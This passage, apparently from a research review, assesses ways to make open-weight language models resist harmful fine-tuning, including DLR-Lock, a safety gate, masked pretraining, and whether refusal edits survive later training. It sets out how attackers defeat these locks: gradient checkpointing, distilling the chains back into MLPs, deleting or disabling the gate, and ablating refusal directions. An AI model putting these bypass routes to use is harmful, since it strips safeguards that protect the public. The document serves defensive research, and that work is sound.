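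A selective lock would be far more useful. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to slow down harmful tasks only. They use the condition number, which is the Hessian's largest singular value divided by its smallest:

κ(H) = σ_max / σ_min

A high value means very uneven curvature, as in the rescaled toy network. Their method trains a model to have a high κ on a harmful dataset and a low one on a harmless dataset. In the simplest case, an attacker trains only a final linear layer on top of fixed features. If X holds the inputs and the matrix θ produces the features, the Hessian is

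H = θᵀXᵀXθ

The harmful and harmless tasks share θ and differ only in X, so the defender can treat them differently only if the two datasets vary along different directions. If the datasets have the same main directions in the same order of importance, no θ can maximize κ for one task and minimize it for the other. Zheng and colleagues got the method to work on image classifiers but didn't test language models.

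Rosati and colleagues suggest using this idea to make SpecDef selective, by linking particular singular values to particular kinds of data, but they haven't tried it. Nguyen and colleagues report some selectivity in language models. Their method, BECON, trains the model to have more uneven curvature and small gradients on harmful examples. They found that the treated models resisted harmful fine-tuning and mostly remained trainable on harmless tasks. But BECON changes the model by gradient descent on harmful data, so it lacks SpecDef's guarantee that the outputs stay the same.

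## Can replaced or inserted layers make retraining costly or selective?

SpecDef rescales a model's existing matrices. DLR-Lock, which Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026, instead replaces every MLP with a long chain of very thin layers that computes nearly the same thing. Running the chain takes about as much arithmetic as running the MLP, but training it takes far more memory or time. The researchers aim to impose this burden on all retraining, harmless or not.

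### A chain of thin layers

Each layer in the chain adds a small correction to a running vector, much as a transformer block does:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ Norm(hᵢ))

The matrix Vᵢ reduces a vector of width d to r numbers, σ is the SiLU function, and Uᵢ expands the result to width d. The scalar αᵢ starts at zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, d is 1,024 and r is 32, so one thin layer has about 67,000 weights. The original MLP has 9.4 million, so 141 thin layers can replace it within the same number of weights, or almost 4,000 across the model's 28 blocks.

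When the model is only answering requests, the computer needs just the latest vector. Once it has h₁, it can overwrite h₀. Training has to go back through the chain afterwards, and the gradient at each layer depends on the vector that entered it. Take a chain of two layers acting on single numbers:

h₁ = h₀ + a₁h₀²

h₂ = h₁ + a₂h₁²

With h₀ = 1 and weights a₁ = a₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 2.625. The slope of the output is h₁² = 2.25 with respect to a₂, and (1 + 2a₂h₁)h₀² = 2.5 with respect to a₁. Computing these slopes requires both h₀ and h₁, so the computer must either store every intermediate vector or recalculate it.

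Freezing the chains and training only the attention layers doesn't avoid this. Gradients for the early attention layers still have to pass back through the later chains, and the slope of each normalisation step depends on its input. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, a frozen chain stores about 1,056 numbers per token and layer:

8,192 tokens × 28 blocks × 141 layers × 1,056 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 68 gigabytes

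That alone nearly fills an 80-gigabyte H100, and every such run by Sakamoto and colleagues ran out of memory.

An attacker can get around the memory problem with gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that stores only some of the vectors and recomputes the rest, which takes more computing time. With checkpointing, training the locked model took at most 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 that the original model needed without it.

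### Fitting the chain to the old MLP

No formula turns an MLP into such a chain, so the developer has to train the chains to imitate the MLPs. This happens in two phases. Let z be the residual stream after attention, f(z) the stream after the original MLP has added its output, and g(z) the chain's version. The first phase trains each chain separately to minimise the relative error

‖g(z) − f(z)‖² / ‖f(z)‖²

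Small errors in 28 chains add up. After 500,000 steps of this phase, the perplexity of Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText was 182, compared with 21.5 for the original. The second phase therefore trains all the chains together to match the original model's next-token probabilities, with attention and embeddings frozen. At each position, it takes the 1,000 tokens that the original rated most likely and minimises

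Σ p_original(t) · log(p_original(t) / p_locked(t))

After 100,000 steps, WikiText perplexity had fallen to 23.4. The table shows three Qwen3 models before and after locking. The first column of scores gives perplexity on Nemotron-CC, the web text used to fit the chains. ARC-Challenge contains science exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation.

| Model | Nemotron-CC perplexity | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
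|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.9 → 14.9 | 40.3 → 36.8 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 47.3 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.95 → 11.94 | 55.4 → 48.5 | 43.0 → 38.9 | 60.4 → 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.57 → 9.06 | 73.0 → 58.1 | 56.7 → 49.7 | 74.9 → 70.1 |

The two smaller models predict web text as well as before but have lost some knowledge, and the largest lost 15 points on MMLU. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute these losses to using the same 0.82 billion tokens in the second phase for every model, regardless of size, and to differences between Nemotron-CC and Qwen's original training data. Tripling the length of the second phase brought the smallest model's WikiText perplexity back to 21.5.

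To remove the mismatch in data, the team also pretrained its own models on Nemotron-CC and locked them with the same text. Locking lowered their accuracy by at most 2.9 points on any test. But these models scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, which is no better than guessing, so the result can't show whether locking preserves the knowledge of a strong model.

None of these tests measures refusal. A developer who locks a chat model using ordinary web text could weaken its refusals, since such text contains few examples of harmful requests being refused. As a precaution, the developer could add such examples to the second phase.

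### The locking factor

Most tests of resistance to retraining give the attacker a fixed number of steps. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, object that someone who holds the weights can simply train for longer. The locking factor, κ, measures the cost of reaching a given result instead:

κ = GPU-hours to bring the locked model to a given quality / GPU-hours to bring the original to the same quality

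The locked model must also perform about as well as the original before any fine-tuning. Otherwise, a developer could get a high κ by breaking the model. The work of applying the lock doesn't count, because the developer does it only once.

The attacker in this definition knows exactly how the lock works, which rules out several simpler designs. One of these rescales neighbouring matrices, much as SpecDef does. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small problem, fitting the product of two 64 × 64 matrices to a target. A multiplier of 100 raises a lower bound on the condition number by a factor of 100⁴, or 100 million. Plain gradient descent then barely progressed, but Adam still converged, more slowly, at all three learning rates tested. SpecDef uses much larger multipliers, but an attacker who spots its paired layers can multiply them together to recover the original matrix.

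A developer could also try to surround the released weights with a barrier of steep loss by training the model with a penalty for low curvature while keeping its outputs close to the original's. In small experiments by the same team, stronger penalties changed the outputs more but never produced as much curvature as simple rescaling, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Applying the penalty to only one layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, didn't help.

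DLR-Lock avoids the first problem because an attacker who can see the chains still has no formula for turning them back into MLPs.

### How much more does retraining cost?

The main test was to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText for 5,000 steps at four learning rates. The locked model's lowest loss was 2.50, compared with 2.34 for the original. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach 2.50, and its training diverged at the highest learning rate.

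Checkpointing adds to this. Training normally takes about six arithmetic operations per weight and token, and recomputing the discarded vectors raises that to eight. Multiplying the two gives the cost floor that Sakamoto and colleagues report:

4.8 × 8/6 = 6.4

Better software cannot remove this difference in arithmetic as long as the attacker recomputes. An attacker with more memory could skip the recomputation, which would lower the figure to 4.8.

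Retraining the locked model took 109 times as many GPU-hours as retraining the original. That overstates the lock's strength, because the team used unoptimised software that launches thousands of tiny operations one at a time. This software slows even ordinary use of the locked model by a factor of 11.6. A full training step took 5.33 seconds, compared with 0.22 for the original. Compiling the code, which lets the graphics card replay the whole sequence at once, narrowed the gap per step from 24 times to 5.3. The locked model also needed 4.8 times as many tokens, so a fairer estimate of the total difference for a competent attacker is probably about 25 times. Even without compiling, all 5,000 steps would take about seven and a half hours on one H100.

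Part of the gap in tokens could come from the locked model's slightly worse start. Qwen3-1.7B is a cleaner test because locking hardly changed its WikiText perplexity. Its locked version still needed ten times as many tokens as the original, so the gap doesn't depend on the original starting out better.

The result depends heavily on what the attacker wants to teach the model. The table shows how many times more tokens the locked versions of the team's own models needed to reach the same loss as the unlocked versions. For sentiment, it compares steps to reach 90% accuracy instead.

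| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Maths reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

On the sentiment task, the lock only made each training step slower. Sakamoto and colleagues think the original model already separates positive from negative reviews, so fine-tuning has little to change in the layers they replaced. The same may be true of removing refusals. The harmful-answers row doesn't show whether it is, because these models had never learned to refuse, and the team measured how well the models predicted harmful text rather than what they wrote. Zheng and colleagues removed every refusal from a Llama chat model with ten training examples, and making such a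 short run 25 times more expensive would deter almost nobody.

**The length of the chain doesn't explain why the locked model learns less from each token.** Sakamoto and colleagues varied the length from 142 layers to one, keeping the number of weights the same. All the versions ended at about the same loss, including the one with a single wide layer, which is close to an ordinary MLP. Longer chains only made each step slower and use more memory. They attribute the weaker learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the rest of the network. It could also come from relearning the MLPs on much less data than the original saw, since every locked version went through that too.

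### What the lock costs ordinary users

A chain has to run its layers in order, so it's slower than an MLP even when the total arithmetic is the same. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote software that keeps the running vector in the chip's fastest memory. With it, the locked Qwen3-8B took 1.22 times as long as the original to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens, and 5.9 times as long to read a single prompt of 128 tokens.

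The figures cover only reading the prompt. When writing an answer, a model produces one token at a time for each user, which is closer to the short-prompt case, so someone chatting with a locked model at home might notice a serious slowdown. A provider that combines many users' requests would see a smaller one. Chains of 35 layers reduce the delay for long prompts to 4%, but training steps then also take less computation.

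The special software contains no training code. An attacker could write some, but it couldn't be as fast, because training has to move every intermediate vector out to slower memory and back.

### Turning the chains back into MLPs

An attacker can also reverse the developer's procedure by training ordinary MLPs to imitate the chains. For Qwen3-0.6B, the run that came close to the best recovery with the least compute took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.3 × 10¹⁸ for applying the lock. The attack therefore takes roughly 50 times as much compute as the 5,000-step fine-tuning run on the original model, so it would not be worth it for one small task.

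But only one person has to recover the MLPs. They can then publish them, and everyone else can fine-tune the result with the usual amount of compute. Recovery also takes only modest compute for a model of this size. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the arithmetic in about five hours, plus the time needed to run the locked model as a teacher.

The recovered model was still improving when the experiments ended, so a full recovery would take more computation. Sakamoto and colleagues also argue that attackers lack the developer's training data. With four times the computation, recovery reached a perplexity of 15.2 using the text the team had used to lock the model and 15.7 using a cleaned public web collection, so the wrong data made recovery less efficient but didn't prevent it.

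### A gate for harmful examples only

DLR-Lock slows down a hospital that adapts a model to its own records as much as it slows down a criminal. The Unidirectional Safety Gate, published in August 2026, tries to stop a model learning from harmful examples while leaving other training alone. It inserts two layers after the last transformer block. The first multiplies the activation h by a number that depends on h:

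y = O(h) = (hᵀWh)h

The second undoes this:

h = y / (yᵀWy)^(1/3)

This works because, if s = hᵀWh, then y = sh and yᵀWy = s²·hᵀWh = s³. The cube root of yᵀWy is therefore s, which the second layer has to divide out.

The developer uses a set of harmful questions and answers to choose W, which projects activations onto directions where the harmful ones are zero or very small. This is the reverse of a null-space edit that protects harmless requests. Suppose harmful activations vary only along the first of two coordinates. W then removes the first coordinate and keeps the second. For a harmless activation of (3, 2), s is 4, the cubic layer outputs (12, 8), and the inverse layer returns (3, 2). For a harmful activation of (5, 0), s is 0 and the cubic layer outputs (0, 0), from which nothing can recover the original.

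In practice, the gate uses directions in which harmful activations are small but not exactly zero, so that the inverse works. On 500 harmless test inputs, the most likely next token was always the same in the altered Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B models as in the originals.

### Why a layer that changes nothing can't block a gradient

The cubic layer seems to block harmful gradients by itself. Its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that says how each output responds to each input, is

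J_O = sI + 2h(Wh)ᵀ

For a harmful example, Wh is nearly zero, so both terms are small and the cubic layer greatly shrinks the gradient passing back through it. But the gradient reaches the inverse layer first, and that layer enlarges it by the same factor.

A one-dimensional example shows this. With W = 1, the cubic layer computes h³ and the inverse takes the cube root. At h = 0.1, the slope of the cube is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, and the slope of the cube root at h³ = 0.001 is about 33.3, so their product is 1.

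The same holds for any pair of differentiable layers that cancel out. If G undoes O for all activations near h, then G(O(h)) = h there, and the chain rule gives

J_G J_O = I

Earlier layers receive the gradient e that arrives from above, multiplied by the transposes of these Jacobians:

J_Oᵀ J_Gᵀ e = (J_G J_O)ᵀ e = e

They therefore learn what they would have learned without the insertion, apart from rounding errors. This doesn't depend on the cubic formula, because no smooth insertion can leave a model's outputs unchanged throughout a region and also change the gradients passing through the insertion. The argument doesn't apply when s is exactly zero, but the insertion then also destroys the model's output.

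The blocking in the experiments comes from a separate rule in the training code. It measures how much of an activation survives the projector,

r(h) = ‖Wh‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. The rule operates only during the backward pass, so it has no effect on the model's answers. It works only if the attacker's training program runs it.

### How the gate performed

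The developers fine-tuned the last five blocks of each model on harmful questions and answers. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after this fine-tuning. Antibody, a defence trained into the model, was the strongest of three earlier methods in four of the six comparisons. The last column shows how many harmless training examples got through the gate.

| Model and harmful data | Before | After, no defence | After, Antibody | After, gate | Harmless examples passed |
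|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, JailbreakBench | 4 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B, HarmBench | 5 | 29 | 19 | 5 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B, BeaverTails | 7 | 21.5 | 13.5 | 7 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 1 | 74 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 4 | 37 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 3.5 | 78 | 7 | 3.5 | 69 |

With the gate, attack success didn't change in any of the six cases. The setup makes this almost inevitable, because the developers set the threshold τ high enough to block all the harmful examples they held, including those the attacker would use. With those examples blocked, the model receives no gradients and stays the same. For JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the developers used the same 100 harmful examples to build the layer and to attack the model. For BeaverTails, they built the layer from 100 examples and used another 100 to set the threshold.

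A real attacker would use different data from the examples used to build the layer. Harmful examples outside that set still tended to have lower r(h) than harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped on BeaverTails, where the harmless examples resemble the harmful ones more closely. Blocking every harmful example there also blocked 21% of the harmless ones for Qwen and 31% for Llama. The models could still answer those harmless requests but couldn't learn from them.

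Collecting more harmful examples makes the overlap worse. Each new example removes directions from the null space, and for HarmBench the exact null space disappeared after 14 examples in Qwen and 13 in Llama. An approximate null space can handle more examples. A gate built from about 200 harmful BeaverTails examples, and required to block 95% of them, still let through all the harmless test examples, but one built from 500 let through just over 60%.

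**Training that passes through the gate can also disable it.** The developers kept the threshold fixed and continued to train Qwen on data unlike the examples they had used to set it. The gate still blocked every harmful example at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, but at the higher rate the share of harmless examples that passed fell from 79% to 59%. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, the activations had moved so far that the gate let everything through. An attacker might therefore start with harmless data and a high learning rate, then introduce the harmful examples later, if the model is still useful by then.

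### What if the attacker removes the gate?

The gate is designed for what its paper calls a partially protected open-weight release, in which most weights remain trainable but a small safety component stays in place. The design assumes that nobody can remove this component at negligible cost.

Their design makes the assumption hard to meet. The two inserted layers cancel out, so an attacker can delete both and connect the last transformer block directly to the output layer. The model then gives the same answers as before, and the attacker can train all its weights on any data. Running the gate on secure hardware wouldn't prevent this if the weights on both sides were public. The output layer also comes after the gate, so an attacker could train that layer on harmful examples even with the gate intact.

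The developers suggest fusing the inverse layer with the transformer block that follows it, by training a single new block to replace both. Deleting the cubic layer would then damage the model. Fusing them requires moving the cubic layer earlier, because no transformer block follows it in the main experiments. So far the developers have made only a preliminary attempt with limited data.

Fusion makes the cubic layer harder to remove, but it doesn't make the gradient rule harder to switch off. If the cubic layer and the fused block together compute the same function as the original block, then by the chain rule their combined Jacobian is also the same. Without the gradient rule, harmful gradients would pass through them just as they did through the original block.

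### Locking a model during pretraining

Private Mask Pre-Training, a method from early 2026, makes retraining selective in a different way. It distinguishes between users rather than between training examples. Early in pretraining, the developer picks a subset of the weights, typically 70%, and from then on trains only those:

θ ← θ − η(M ⊙ ∇L)

The mask M is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. The developer publishes all the final weights but keeps M secret. Ordinary fine-tuning then also changes the weights that pretraining left fixed, which raises the loss steeply. Someone with the mask can avoid this by updating only the chosen weights.

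In tests with TinyLlama on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fine-tuning with the mask worked as well as or better than fine-tuning without it. Neither changing the learning rate nor training for longer made up for the missing mask. The experiments were small, with 20,000 pretraining steps on a single graphics card. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that models with and without the mask both scored near chance on tasks with two possible answers, so the results can't show that the method preserves a capable model's abilities.

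The mask may not stay secret either. Its developers argue that an attacker can't find it from the gradients, because the gradients of the trained and fixed weights overlap. But their plot leaves out gradients close to zero, most of which belong to the fixed weights. An attacker could use these near-zero gradients to guess where the mask is.

A developer can't add this protection to a finished model. It requires some weights to have stayed fixed during pretraining while the others adapted to them, and in an ordinary model all the weights were trained together. Choosing a mask afterwards would not change the published weights, so the developer would have to repeat the pretraining.

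## Does ordinary later training erase an added property?

Most edited models have no protection against further training, so anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it to answer customers or write code. People who do this usually don't mean to change how safely the model behaves. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits survive this kind of training.

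They edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit weakened or removed the refusal direction, so the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. The other strengthened a direction associated with short answers. Both edits use the same kind of projection as Han and Takahashi's safety patch, but the refusal edit subtracts the projection instead of adding it.

The team then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. In supervised training, the models learned to reproduce 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning, the models answered prompts from a set of conversations, a separate reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

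### How much of the behaviour survived?

Glass and colleagues measured refusal on 100 harmful requests, and brevity by the average length of answers to 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary. Behavioural preservation is the share of the edit's effect that remains after training:

preservation = (original − trained) / (original − edited)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of the harmful requests originally, 1% after the edit and 51% after supervised training. Its preservation is (96 − 51) / (96 − 1) = 0.47, so the edit kept 47% of its effect. A value of 0% means the original behaviour has fully returned. A value above 100% means the behaviour moved further from the original during training.

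| Model | Refusal edit, supervised | Refusal edit, reinforcement | Brevity edit, supervised | Brevity edit, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 100% | 118% | 109% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 101% | 122% | 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15% | 98% | 29% | 113% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −4% | 89% | −3% | 96% |
| Mean | 31% | 98% | 73% | 103% |

Both edits survived reinforcement learning almost completely. After supervised training, the refusal edit had lost more than two thirds of its effect on average. The brevity edit kept 73% of its effect on average, but it survived fully in the three Llama models and mostly or entirely disappeared in the other two. Qwen's low score is partly an artefact of its short answers. They were only 31 tokens long before the edit, which removed 14 tokens, so a rebound of 10 counts as a large loss.

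The formula compares each trained model with the original before any training, which can mislead if the training changes the behaviour. The clearest case is SOLAR, where supervised training raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited model ended at 62%. The edit still made a 17-percentage-point difference, although its preservation score is below zero. Across all five models, the edited versions refused 61% of harmful requests after supervised training, and unedited versions with the same training refused 94%. That 33-point gap is about 39% of the original gap, a little better than the reported 31%.

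For the brevity property, Glass and colleagues report this control only for reinforcement learning. Unedited models averaged 96 tokens in that case and edited ones 59, so the edit clearly still worked. The scores of 118% and 122% after supervised training could come partly from OpenOrca itself, if its answers taught the models to be brief.

### The edit was still in the weights

The obvious explanation for the return of refusal is that gradient descent put the edited weights back. To check, the team compared two changes to each edited matrix. E is the change made by the edit, and U is the change made by the later training:

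E = W_edited − W_original

U = W_trained − W_edited

share of the edit undone = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

The product ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. The share is 100% if training exactly reverses the edit (U = −E) and about zero if U is unrelated to E.

Across all 20 runs, training undid at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. A second measure tracks how strongly the matrices write along the edited direction, whatever inputs they respond to. By that measure, training restored at most 1.9% of what the edit had changed, and 0.4% on average. Training changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as along random directions, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the weights that the edit had removed.

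**A behaviour can return while the edit stays in place.** In a toy model, a refusal score is the sum of 100 weights, each multiplied by a signal that equals 1 for harmful requests. The first weight is 4, the others are 0, and the model refuses if the score is above 2. An edit sets the first weight to 0, so the model stops refusing. If later training pushes the score up, gradient descent raises all the weights equally because they receive the same signal. Once each weight reaches 0.04, the score is back to 4, but the first weight has regained only 1% of its original value.

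Information about harm is also available in many places in real models. Cao and colleagues could still read it from the activations of models that had stopped refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. Supervised training could build a new route to refusal in an edited model, or strengthen an old one.

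Glass and colleagues didn't establish how refusal returned, however. They measured only the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, so they don't know what happened in the weights that compute queries, keys and values. They also didn't remove the refusal direction a second time to see whether the recovered refusals still depended on it. A small change in the weights could have a large effect if it acts mainly on harmful requests, and the share of the edit that was undone was largest, at 0.27% on average, in the runs where refusal returned. Across all 20 runs, the recovery of behaviour correlated only weakly with the recovery measured in the weights (0.23, not statistically significant), but 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest link.

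### Was it the algorithm or the data?

Glass and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that reinforcement learning preserves edits better than supervised training does, because the two kinds of training used different data and settings.

An estimated 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples are refusals, which amounts to roughly 260 demonstrations of the behaviour that the edit had removed. The dataset has no comparable examples that call for long answers, which may be why the brevity edit held up better. The prompts for reinforcement learning also included harmful requests, and the reward model gave harmful answers low scores. But training could reward a refusal only after the model wrote one, and an edited Llama-3.1-8B refused just 1% of harmful requests.

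The supervised runs also used ten times the learning rate (10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻⁶) and more than twice as many steps. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. A clean test would keep the algorithm fixed and vary the share of refusals in the data, but nobody seems to have run one on edited models.

The controls also suggest that the training data matter. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B complied with more than half of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on general instruction data. In the newer experiment, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B still refused 99% of them after full fine-tuning on OpenOrca. The studies differ in datasets and settings, but a few hundred refusals in the training data may account for much of the difference.

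### Would added refusals fade in the same way?

The refusal experiment removed a habit that developers had trained into the models, so its result doesn't settle how well added refusals would survive later training. Later training restored refusal by returning the models to what they already knew how to do, with help from the refusals in OpenOrca. When refusals are added instead, the original model's habit is to answer, and most fine-tuning data consist of answers. Later training might erase the added refusals faster than it restored refusal here, or it might hardly affect them if the data contain no harmful requests.

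The brevity edit is a closer analogy because it strengthens a tendency instead of removing one. But answering briefly on request is a matter of style, and little in the training data conflicts with it. Even so, the edit failed in SOLAR.

The only direct test appears to be a small experiment in an appendix by Abu Shairah and colleagues. They applied ROSI, their edit that strengthens the refusal direction, to the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They then trained the model with LoRA for 3,000 steps on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and tested it on 550 harmful requests. They also tried applying ROSI after the LoRA training, and tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the LoRA update to protect safety.

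| What they did to the model | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% |
| LoRA | 82.7% |
| LoRA, then ROSI | 85.5% |
| ROSI, then LoRA | 98.6% |
| SafeLoRA | 95.5% |
| SafeLoRA, then ROSI | 98.9% |
| ROSI, then SafeLoRA | 100.0% |

After training, the model complied with about 95 of the 550 requests without the edit, and about 8 when the edit was applied before training. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that ROSI moves the model to a region of weights where later training erodes its safety less easily. A simpler possibility is that the edit makes harmful requests start further on the refusal side, so the same amount of drift moves fewer of them into compliance.

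This result is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that ROSI protects existing refusals than that the refusals it adds survive later training. The original model already refused 99.8% of these requests, so ROSI had almost nothing to add on this test. Its visible gains for this model were on jailbreaks, and the appendix doesn't report jailbreak results after training. It also doesn't report whether the edited and trained model refused more harmless requests. The result comes from one model and one dataset, without repeated runs.

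The edit's survival is also less surprising because the later training used LoRA, which freezes the original matrices. The ROSI edit stayed in them unchanged, and only the adapter could counteract it. Training all the weights might have had a larger effect.

The order of the steps mattered a lot, since ROSI recovered less than three points when it was applied after LoRA. The team thinks this is because refusal is hard to restore once fine-tuning has disrupted it. Chhabra and colleagues had more success with a medical version of the same chat model. But they also applied their method after fine-tuning, as Han and Takahashi did with their patch. Tests of such repairs can't show how long they would last if someone trained the model again.

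Evidence on whether inserted parts survive later training is just as limited. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports only that its gradient gate keeps "a degree of" its blocking ability after harmless training.

### What happens to edited facts

Researchers have tested the durability of factual edits much more thoroughly. These edits add something new to the model, such as a new answer to a question, so in that respect they are closer to added refusals. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated questions, testing 254 combinations of model, method and data.

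The table compares AlphaEdit, which uses null-space projection to protect existing knowledge, with MEMIT, an older method without that constraint. It gives the share of edits that worked in Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. An edit worked if the model produces the new answer.

| Method and number of edits | Before | After LoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
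| MEMIT, 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT, 1,000 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | 84.3% | 46.0% | 24.4% |

With 1,000 edits, LoRA training lowered AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.23% to 50.45%, the largest drop that Cheng and colleagues highlight for LoRA. MEMIT lost only five points, but it started with far fewer working edits, and AlphaEdit still had slightly more after training. The evidence against AlphaEdit is stronger with 100 edits, where it started ahead of MEMIT and finished 18 points behind.

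The damage also depends on the model. In GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, both methods kept about 85% success after LoRA with 1,000 edits, and more than 98% after training all the weights. This is the reverse of Llama 2, where training all the weights did far more harm than LoRA.

Average scores can hide how many individual edits change. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, a dataset with an easier test, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the success rate by less than 5 points. Yet 22% of the edits that had worked stopped working, while others that had failed began to work. Cheng and colleagues think edits made together can interfere with one another, so erasing one may allow another to work. Refusal rates could hide similar changes if a model starts to answer one type of harmful request but refuses more of another.

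When fine-tuning erases an edited fact, it doesn't always restore the original. One model placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris before an edit changed its answer to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. This is consistent with measurements of the activations, which fine-tuning shifted by more than the edit had and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's shift.

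### Why null-space edits may be fragile

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit loses more of its edits because it stores them in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Those directions barely affect the loss during fine-tuning, so training can write new information into them without penalty.

This explanation is incomplete. If a training example sends the vector x into a matrix W, plain gradient descent changes W by −ηexᵀ, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For an input n at right angles to x, the output then changes by

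−ηe(x·n) = 0

Plain gradient descent doesn't change how a layer responds to a direction n that never occurs in its training inputs. LoRA can change this response, because its matrix A starts with random values and responds to every direction. Once training makes B non-zero, the adapter adds BAn to the layer's output for n, and the loss doesn't discourage this because n is absent from the training data. The Adam optimiser can also change the response, because it rescales each weight's update separately.

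Changes elsewhere in the model are another likely cause. Suppose a question about an edited fact produces the vector (10, 1), and the null-space edit can respond only to the second coordinate. If later training shifts the vector to (10, 0.5), the edit loses half its effect. An unconstrained edit that responds to the whole vector (10, 1) would lose only about 0.5%. The null-space constraint, which protects existing abilities, could thus make an edit more sensitive to small shifts in its input. The same could happen to AlphaSteer, the null-space component that adds refusals, but its developers didn't test it under later training.

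Training can break an edit without changing the edited weights. Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit changes to Llama 2, then froze the edited layers and trained only the others. The edits' success rate fell from 96% to 72%. With 1,000 edits, it fell from 100% to 60%.

They also report that training every layer did less damage than this, leaving 98% and 90.55% of the edits working. That would be surprising, and it may be a mistake, because their main results list the same two figures for a different model, GPT2-XL, after training with a variant of LoRA. For Llama 2, the same row gives 61% and 56.9%, which would make training every layer the most damaging option.

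### Keeping later training away from the edit

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts in GPT-2 XL with 100 facts learned in pretraining. Editing reduced the model's accuracy on the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%. Four kinds of later training then left that accuracy almost unchanged, but the edited facts mostly faded faster. The difference depended on the editing method and the training data. ROME, which edits a single layer, did best when the later training used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, and much worse on other data.

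Freezing part of the model helped preserve the edits. Wen and Zhang placed the edits in the early layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they trained only the layers after the 40th, the edited facts lasted as well as the pretrained ones. When they instead trained five consecutive layers, the edits degraded most if those five were centred on the edited layer.

This seems to conflict with the Llama 2 result, where edits failed even though their own layers were frozen, but the difference may be in which other layers changed. An edit near the bottom of a model still receives the same inputs if only the top layers are trained, whereas training every layer except the edited ones can change the layers below the edit and therefore its inputs. ROSI spreads its refusal edit over every layer, so protecting the whole edit this way would require freezing the whole model.

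Someone who fine-tunes a model can also try to keep its refusal direction from changing. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks how far the direction turns during instruction fine-tuning and adds a loss term that limits the change. Like freezing layers, this requires whoever trains the model to cooperate.

Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after every round of fine-tuning, since finding the edit in the weights is weak evidence that the behaviour survived. They prefer to add the direction to the activations instead of the weights when the developer controls how the model runs, because the developer can then estimate the direction again after training. The developer of an open-weight model can publish the test and the editing code, but has to rely on other people to use them.

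## Does safety put in by training last longer?

Ordinary refusal training is easy to outlast because fine-tuning on harmless data often erodes it. A fairer comparison for structural changes is safety training designed to last. Some of these methods harden a finished model against attack, and others begin during pretraining.

### Training against simulated attacks

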